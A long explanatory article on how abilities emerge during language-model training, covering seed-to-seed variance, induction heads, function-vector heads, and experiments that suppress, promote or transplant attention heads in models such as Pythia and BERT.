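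Zhao and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, repeated the task with 80 seeds. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%, so a larger model could do far worse than a typical small one. The team also varied the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, and the mean score jumped from near 0% to 80% when this share reached 10%. In this case, the odds of success changed abruptly. The claim that they change smoothly comes from particular tasks and ranges of size, and it doesn't hold for every change that improves a model.

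Larger models may have better odds simply because they make more attempts. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which small networks had to learn whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. With 50 runs per setting, wider networks succeeded more often. As an idealised model of this, suppose that each of H units has an independent probability q of finding the pattern, and that one success is enough. Then

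P(success) = 1 − (1 − q)^H

If q is 0.1, the network succeeds 57% of the time with 8 units, 81% with 16 and 97% with 32. The probability of success rises smoothly with width, although each network either finds the pattern or misses it.

### Repeated runs outside the original experiments

Earlier work on addition had found that chance matters. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten models on sums of up to 40 digits, using the same data in the same order. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and solved new sums of the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits varied widely. Changing the order of the data also had a large effect.

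However, length generalization may be an unusually favourable test for this view. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoids it when comparing model designs because the results depend so much on seeds and data order. On ordinary benchmarks, Allen-Zhu found that changing the seed shifted the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models by 2 to 4 points. That is enough to make a comparison between two designs unreliable, but far smaller than the gap between the clusters on addition.

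The closest thing to a replication in language models trained from scratch comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who found that some small Pythia models learned to repeat a series of numbers while others of the same size never did. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released most of the same runs and found their benchmark scores largely stable. They counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. This rule is badly suited to finding clusters, because if five runs scored high and five scored low, each would be only about one standard deviation from the mean. Still, the scores were close together. Naomi Saphra co-wrote both *PolyPythias* and the paper by Zhao and colleagues.

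Both results can be right, because Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single prompts. They found that a model learns to solve different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over hundreds of questions can be stable even if chance decides whether the model solves many of them. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers on two science tests. Models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They got similar numbers of questions right, but often not the same questions. Total scores are more likely to form two clusters when a single rule or answer format affects every question, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

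Some changes during training happen in every run, with luck playing no visible part in whether they occur. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period when a 160-million-parameter Pythia model does worse than chance at choosing between names. The same dip appeared in nine other runs with different seeds, data orders or initial parameters.

### Seven billion parameters and beyond

At larger sizes there are very few repeated runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a training method on models, the largest of which has at least 3 billion parameters. Because of the cost, it reports one run for most configurations and three for the most important. Three runs are too few to estimate the probability of success precisely. Even if all three succeed, the probability could be as low as 37% at the usual 5% significance level. With ten successes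 in ten runs, the lower limit is 74%.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial parameters. After 210 billion tokens, the standard deviation between runs was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, where the mean was 70%, and 0.5 points on GSM8K, where the mean was 4.1%. The widest spreads were about 2 points, on tests with fewer than 200 questions. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as a sign that performance can vary substantially between runs even at larger scales, but performance varied little between these runs.

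The results from these ten models don't settle the matter, because all ten were still at chance on MMLU, with a mean of 25.9%. A test on which every run fails can't show whether some runs would succeed before others. The models already knew some of the material, since they averaged 37.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.12, when Madaan and colleagues had them compare the texts of the possible answers instead of choosing a letter. A 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy and continuous score on the standard version both rose suddenly after about 800 billion tokens, but Madaan and colleagues trained only one such model.

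Chance may matter less as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. However, common words converged more reliably than rare ones, and an average over ordinary text includes few of the tokens that determine whether a model gets a hard sum or an exam question right.

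Nobody has trained many seeds at the size of today's leading models, but smaller models would be enough for a useful test. Training ten copies of Madaan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model with different seeds, each on 800 billion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, twice the training compute of GPT-3. Training would have to continue somewhat past that point to catch runs whose scores rise late. If all ten scores rose at nearly the same token count, chance would have little to do with the jump on MMLU at this size. If some rose hundreds of billions of tokens after others, a curve with one run per size could put the threshold almost anywhere in that range.

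## The component view: induction heads that form in a short window

The explanations so far all start from a model's outputs, measured as task scores, loss or the spread of results across training runs. Other researchers think the more informative event happens inside the model, when attention heads take on a new function. They argue for examining the parts that changed, because task scores reflect those changes only indirectly. Their best example is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues described how it works and found it in every model they trained with more than one layer. They even saw its arrival in the training loss, which averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would barely affect it.

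### A circuit in two layers

Suppose the input is "red seven blue four red", with each word a single token. An induction circuit needs two heads to raise the probability that "seven" comes next. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token at the current position. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the last token, "red", and its keys from those records.

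| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Matches the query "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | seven | red | yes |
| 3 | blue | seven | no |
| 4 | four | blue | no |
| 5 | red | four | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the token there, "seven", into the prediction. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

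In a one-layer model, each key depends only on its own token and position. A head therefore cannot tell from the key for "seven" at position 2 whether "red" or "blue" came before it. It can find the earlier "red", but all it can copy from there is "red". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that for a one-layer model to do the task on inputs of n tokens, the product of the number of heads, the length of their vectors and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer model needs only one head per layer and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

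The proof uses inputs in which a question mark precedes one of many bits, and the model must output that bit when it reaches a final question mark. A head in a one-layer model takes a weighted average over all positions, so the bits' contribution to that average does not depend on which bit is marked. The contribution must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits, which is more than a small model can hold.

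The theorem does not rule out that a wide one-layer model could succeed on inputs of limited length. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 768 numbers per token and inputs of 8,192 tokens, which is well within what the theorem allows. Their one-layer models still never developed induction heads, so the difficulty of learning such a solution probably matters as well as its size.

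Some models get the same result through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an early head finds the previous "red" and passes on its position, and a later head then attends to the token after it. They define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because mechanisms are hard to analyse in large models with multi-layer perceptrons. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and an induction head must also raise that token's probability.

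### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues connect these heads to in-context learning, the use of information in the input without any change to the parameters. Many researchers use this term for few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues use it for something more general, that tokens become easier to predict as the text before them gets longer. Their in-context learning score is the comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens mentioned earlier, averaged over many texts:

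score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A score of −0.4 nats means that, on geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers, and some of these had attention heads but no multi-layer perceptrons. The full-scale ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with at least two layers, the in-context learning score improved abruptly in the same window in which the induction heads formed. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it briefly fell faster.

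The window fell between about 1 and 3 billion tokens in the small models and between 2.5 and 5 billion in the large ones. Its width is uncertain for the large models because Olsson and colleagues saved checkpoints of them only each time the number of training steps doubled. The whole window is about as wide as the gap between two of those checkpoints. The small models are better evidence that the change is abrupt, because they have a checkpoint roughly every 50 million tokens.

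Giving the timing as a percentage of training can also mislead, because the percentage depends on the length of the run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates the induction circuit in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to about 23 billion tokens. That is much later than in Olsson and colleagues' models, but still less than 1% of the way through a 3-trillion-token run.

The predictions that changed during the window were those an induction head should affect. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

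This evidence does not show that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model may learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would make induction heads and many other two-layer mechanisms possible. The heads would then form at the same time as the improvement but account for only part of it.

### Six arguments of unequal strength

To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

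new key at j = σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1)

The model learns α for each head, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. In the example above, the key for "seven" now includes some of the key for "red", so the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones, and both of these happened.

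Barez and colleagues explain that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment provides evidence about the cause because it changes when the heads form. The change isn't perfectly targeted, however, because it makes any use of the previous token easier, not just induction.

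Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, tests in which they removed a head's output from a model. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with multi-layer perceptrons, which may interact with the heads. They did not ablate the full-scale models.

For large models, the argument that induction heads drive in-context learning rests partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random tokens as an induction head should, but also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another passed the same copying test and, on lines such as "June grape: 1", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Such behavior is plausible because an induction head compares whatever earlier layers have written, which could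 be meanings as well as exact tokens. The measurements also look much the same from the smallest models to the largest, so Olsson and colleagues think it simplest to assume the same cause at every size.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades each of its own arguments. The table gives the grades for the stronger of its two claims, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, not just some.

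| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with perceptrons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | strong, causal | medium, causal | no evidence |
| The heads also do abstract matching | not graded | not graded | plausibility only |
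| The mechanism should have this effect | weak, mechanistic | not graded | not graded |
| Small and large models look alike | not graded | not graded | analogy only |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

### Why smooth parts produce an abrupt change

The bump cannot come from a harsh metric, because it appears in the loss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, propose that it comes from several parts that are of little use without each other. A simplified version of their toy model has three numbers, a, b and c, which start small, and training adjusts them until their product is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², the pressure on a is

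bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers are 0.1, the pressure on a is about 0.01, so a hardly moves. When all three reach 0.5, the pressure is 0.22 and a changes more than twenty times as fast. If b and c are instead held at 1 from the start, the pressure on a starts at 0.9 and declines smoothly as a approaches its target. The plateau and the drop therefore occur because the three numbers have to develop together.

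In the toy model, the parts barely improve during the plateau because each gets almost no training signal until the others exist. In the earlier argument about exact match, by contrast, a model steadily improves at each step of a task while the score for the whole answer stays low.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on two-layer attention-only models. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the two characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help. The models first learned to choose between the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy, and accuracy stayed at that level for a long time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

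To find the parts responsible, the researchers retrained the model with some of its internal computations fixed in working form from the first step, a method they call clamping. They left only one head active in the second layer to keep the comparison simple.

| Computations supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| None | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
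| Attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | matching and copying | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | the first-layer step and matching | a short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first-layer step and copying | matching | a nearly smooth decline |
| The first-layer step and matching | copying | a smooth decline |

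Singh and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit has three parts: passing on the previous token, matching it against the current one, and copying the result. The abrupt drop in loss nearly disappears only when a single part is left to learn. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first two parts and treated copying as easy. But when the researchers increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn and the drop came later. Using more kinds of character also delayed the drop, because matching took longer to learn.

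The experiment used small models and an artificial task, and Singh and colleagues say only that the interaction "may" explain the abrupt change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied another minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training in their modified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found in experiments that 3 of these dimensions account for the induction head. In their setting, the time it takes for the head to emerge grows with the square of the input length.

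Singh and colleagues also found that ablating heads one at a time can make all of them seem unimportant. In the full model, which had eight heads in the second layer, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet the model scored 98% with only the strongest head, and the same with only the other heads.

### Function-vector heads

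The in-context learning score hardly varies with model size, but few-shot learning improves with it, as GPT-3's addition results show. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, and the score doesn't reflect this early gain. Much of the improvement in few-shot learning must therefore come from something the score doesn't measure.

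Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that a different group of heads is responsible. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. When researchers add it to a model's internal computation, the model tends to perform the task even without useful examples. Todd and colleagues had introduced a way to find the heads that produce these vectors. They shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples mislead the model, then replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

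Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank similarly high for function vectors.

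This correlation can mislead an ablation study. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks more than removing random heads did. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered it substantially. The difference between the two groups grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

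The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt therefore attribute most of the disagreement to the two meanings of in-context learning. This explanation fits the smallest models less well. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the measure little more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found their clearest effects in small models.

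*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) had reached the opposite conclusion about few-shot tasks. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and InternLM2 with 20 billion, removing a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. On language tasks, removing them eliminated almost all the benefit of the examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt reply that some of the removed heads probably had both functions. This is plausible, but Yin and Steinhardt didn't test either model, and Crosbie and Shutova also found effects when they blocked only the induction pattern of attention instead of removing whole heads. Induction may matter more on tasks where the answer follows from a visible pattern in the prompt.

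A later replication supports the split between the two measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models of the 3-billion-parameter class: an ordinary transformer, one grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads hurt the in-context learning score more. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary one did, although all three had trained on the same text in the same order. How much a component matters therefore depends on the architecture as well as the ability.

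### Heads that change function

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and their scores rose sharply. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

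Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction is a simpler, early version of the function-vector mechanism and makes that mechanism easier to learn. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, which fits this explanation. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them did a lot of damage.

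They suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried something similar with a 1-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the input, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss, so the model gained nothing from predicting it by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

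In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the altered model, only one head reached that level, and it took 1,800 steps. Accuracy at repeating random tokens fell by 66%. The choice of ignored tokens mattered, because a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost as well as the ordinary one after 5,000 steps.

The altered model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that a model could not solve by copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. On prompts where no other example happened to contain the right answer, the altered model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks. The altered model's score on Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, got worse during training, which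 suggests that the measure mostly tracks copying.

The abrupt formation of strong induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning, at least in models of this size. The altered model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out that weak induction helps function-vector heads develop. Accuracy was also low in both models, and harder tasks might depend more on copying.

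### One component and one ability

The claim that one component explains one ability is best supported when the ability is narrow and the model is small. Induction heads explain how a small attention-only transformer predicts repeated text, and the evidence includes a known mechanism, ablations and an intervention on training. They don't explain few-shot learning in general, because "in-context learning" turned out to cover at least two abilities with different main components. The abrupt change is mainly in copying.

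Function-vector heads aren't uniform either, so substituting them for induction heads in the same claim would not fully correct it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the labels in a few-shot prompt. Some, the "writers", supported the right answer, while others, the "cancellers", suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

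In one combination, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Someone who removed only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. The roles also depend on the task, since a group of cancellers from one number task supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms. The pattern may differ in models that have mastered the number tasks, because some of these models could barely do them. The smallest scored 54.6% on one task where guessing gives about 50%.

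The set of induction heads changes during training. Xu tested every head at a series of checkpoints in three models with about a billion active parameters, and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others. Of all the heads in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads later attended mainly to the first token of the input, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. They no longer passed the test for induction heads, but the model still needed them to complete repeated sequences.

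## Do changes in attention heads cause jumps in ability?

The induction head explains one narrow ability in small models. Baherwani and colleagues claim much more broadly that language models gain abilities suddenly because their heads suddenly learn which tokens to attend to. Şahin and colleagues found a case that doesn't fit this claim. Their 1-billion-parameter model, which gained nothing from copying during training, began to improve at few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

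The simplest evidence about cause is the order of the changes. A head that changes after a score has risen can't have caused the rise, while one that changes first may have, though a third change in the model may also have produced both. Removing a head from a finished model can't settle whether it caused the rise, so researchers learn more by stopping the head from forming during training and checking whether the ability still appears. They can also test whether an earlier checkpoint lacks the attention that the head pays at a later one, by copying that attention into the earlier model and checking whether it can then do the task.

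### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied both timing and suppression in BERT. During training, some of BERT's attention heads learn to link grammatically related words. One head may link nouns with their adjectives, and another may link verbs with their objects. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked a word to its correct grammatical partner.

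They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a point if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Both measures rose abruptly. To date each rise, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where the curve accelerates most:

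break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score, t is the training step and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the scores at successive intervals are 20, 21, 40 and 42, the expression equals 18 at the second point and −17 at the third, so the break is at the second point, where the steep climb begins. Because a smooth curve also has a point of greatest acceleration, the formula can locate a jump but can't show that one occurred.

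In all three training runs, the structure rose sharply first, at what Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. The BLiMP score jumped later, at the capabilities onset, while the loss was still falling steeply. They then repeated the measurements with continuous metrics, using the amount of attention on the grammatical neighbour for the heads and p/(p + p̄) for BLiMP, where p belongs to the correct sentence and p̄ to the incorrect one. Both curves still jumped, so a harsh metric doesn't explain these two changes.

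But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished, publicly available BERT models that differed only in their seeds, they found no correlation between the strength of the structure and the BLiMP score. The structure may have no effect on grammatical ability. Or a model may need a certain amount of structure and gain nothing from more, in which case the finished models would all have enough. To decide between these explanations, the researchers had to change the structure themselves.

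### Penalising and rewarding the structure

They did this by adding a term, called a regulariser, to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss on hidden words, and the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from word i to word j in any head, plus the largest from j to i in any head. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards the attention. The table shows averages over three runs for each kind of training.

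| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When Chen and colleagues penalised the structure throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and BLiMP scores ended well below those of the ordinary models. They conclude that the structure is necessary for the development of grammatical ability. The results support a weaker claim. The penalty clearly removed the jump, but the suppressed models still scored 12 to 17 points above guessing, so they had learned a good deal of grammar without the structure. The gap between the suppressed and ordinary models at 300,000 steps is also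 uncertain, because the standard errors on both BLiMP averages are 5 points.

Rewarding the structure lowered the loss early on but left it much higher later, and it barely changed the BLiMP score. Strong grammatical attention is evidently not enough to make a model good at grammar.

The penalty also applies to attention between linked words in any head, specialised or not. A model that can't easily attend from a verb to its subject has trouble getting the information it needs to make them agree, so we would expect poor grammar even if specialisation didn't matter. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured. As evidence of a link, they report that when they shifted the structure onset to other times, the capabilities onset still followed it.

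### Why brief suppression helps

Briefly suppressing the structure slightly improved the models' loss, which is unexpected if grammar depends on the structure. Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps (last row of the table) had a loss 0.02 lower than ordinary models at 100,000 steps, though this gain had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The structure also appeared sooner after brief suppression, and its initial spike was larger.

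This is consistent with the claim that grammar needs the structure, because the structure formed as soon as the penalty was removed. But the penalty also had a second effect. Under suppression, the loss had a separate break at around 6,000 steps, before the structure would normally form. Chen and colleagues attribute this break to an alternative strategy in which the model relies more on distant words and less on nearby grammar. They argue that the two strategies compete, and that a short period without the structure lets the model learn useful things it would otherwise neglect.

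If so, permanent suppression both removes the structure and strengthens its competitor, and either could explain the missing grammar jump. The effect of lifting the penalty at different times also suggests competition. When Chen and colleagues lifted it well after the alternative strategy had taken hold, the sharp rise in structure never came. The worst models were those in which they lifted it during the early break. What the model had already learned affected whether the heads could form at all, so cause also runs from the rest of the model to the heads.

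### Suppressing and promoting other heads

Heads may also influence an ability by changing what the model learns after they form. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well a model's loss on each word predicts how long people take to read it. This fit improves early in training, then peaks and levels off or declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier work put the peak at about 2 billion training tokens.

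Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the peak depended on specialised heads, both grammatical and induction heads, and not on a fixed amount of text. They trained small GPT-2 models with various batch sizes and compared them with Pythia models. The heads formed at very different token counts, and the peak moved with them on three of four sets of reading times. (The exception was MECO, a set with known errors.)

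They then disabled individual heads at checkpoints around the peak and checked whether the effect on the fit correlated with how specialised the head was. None of the 200 correlations stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with penalties on specialised attention. Models with Chen and colleagues' grammatical penalty generally had a better fit at the end of training than ordinary ones, while a similar penalty on copying had mixed effects.

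Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the heads worsen the fit by altering later learning, which would explain why removing one afterwards doesn't help. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the fit still declined in many of the penalised models and the grammatical penalty probably had side effects in GPT-2, as it did in BERT. The study does show that disabling a head at a checkpoint and suppressing it throughout training can give different results.

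Promoting induction heads has changed what models can do less than suppressing them has. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) mixed short strings of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. The strings made induction heads more active. But at 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with these strings averaged 24.3% on 14 standard benchmarks, against 24.2% for a model trained only on natural text with the same compute. On a second group of simple few-shot tasks, the model trained only on natural text did best.

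Sabry and Belz also removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour. Few-shot performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text, although their induction heads were less active before the removal. The extra strings had apparently produced induction behaviour that the models didn't depend on. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows that a head can match patterns, but not that any of the model's abilities depend on that head.

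### Circuits that arrive with the ability

For models that generate text, the broadest evidence on timing comes from the Pythia collection. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked these models on four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In another, it is given a war's start year, 1732, and the first two digits of its end year, 17, and should complete the end year so that it is later than 1732.

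In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for each task's circuit at every checkpoint. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest are scrambled. They then scored the heads in the circuit for known functions. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the improvement on the task with names. The ability to choose a later year appeared immediately after the induction heads.

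Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that these heads are responsible for the improvement. The heads clearly contribute to the finished ability, but the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers scored only heads that belonged to the circuit at each checkpoint, and they note that circuits are generally not meaningful while the model still does the task badly. They might therefore have missed a head that took on its function long before the model could do the task.

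Later checkpoints show that an ability doesn't depend on particular heads for long. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Late in training, another head stopped recognising sequences such as 11, 12 just as a third began recognising them more strongly. The steps of the computation stayed the same while different heads carried them out. If heads cause the ability, it is because some head performs each step, and it needn't be the same head throughout training.

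*Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of ambiguous words, found a similar shift in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Certain heads in the third layer attended more to the word that settles the meaning as the model's performance improved. By the end of training, removing one of these heads did nearly as much damage in that layer as removing two.

These observations are all of jumps during training, whereas most of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected are between finished models of different sizes. Heads could explain both if larger models learn the right attention earlier, as Baherwani and colleagues found in their small models. Larger models would then finish training with an ability that smaller ones had not yet learned. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that larger models learned faster only up to a point. On the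 task with names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Earlier learning in larger models may explain why very small models lack simple skills, but there is no evidence yet that it explains a jump at 13 billion or 175 billion parameters.

### Giving an earlier checkpoint later attention

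Baherwani and colleagues ran the most direct test of the link between attention heads and jumps in ability, using their repeated Pythia runs. They date an ability's emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint where the model's most probable next token is the correct one and the checkpoint before it. This rule is all-or-nothing, but the probability of the correct token also jumped over the same interval. For most of training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, so "abrupt" means within that interval.

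To find what had changed between the two checkpoints, they ran the same prompt through both models and replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier model with those from the later model. The earlier model kept all its own parameters, including those that determine what information a head collects. They did this for each head separately, ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced the attention weights of up to 16 of the top-ranked heads at once. This recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints.

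The researchers repeated the test on four tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in the sentence about John and Mary. Replacing more heads had a larger effect on every task. Copying a string, for example, needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. In the sentence with names, one head's attention from the last word shifted from being largely on "John" to almost entirely on "Mary".

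The earlier model could use the new attention straight away, so it must already have been able to turn what the heads collected into an answer. But it could not find the right tokens, which is why Baherwani and colleagues call attention the bottleneck.

That conclusion holds for the step between two neighbouring checkpoints, with some qualifications. A head's attention weights depend on the output of all earlier layers, including their multi-layer perceptrons. The borrowed weights therefore reflect any improvement in those layers, and the test can't show which parameters changed. Also, in three of the four tasks the answer appears in the prompt, so if a model can already copy, directing its attention to "Mary" nearly supplies the answer.

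The choice of heads is another problem. Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads with the largest effect on a prompt and then measured their combined effect on the same prompt, which is bound to favour the hypothesis. They also left out heads that had come to attend more to the first token from every position, although many of these ranked near the top in early checkpoints. They left them out to focus on heads with an interpretable pattern, so the remaining heads were likely to have one.

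They partly check this by comparing the top 16 heads for different examples of the copying task. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two examples shared about six heads on average, compared with one or two by chance, so the selection is not just noise. But in one run the examples shared only two. Most of the heads that mattered for one example were usually not among the top 16 for another. And since the ability emerges at different times for different examples, a benchmark score could rise gradually even if attention caused a jump on each example.

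### Supplying the pattern from the start

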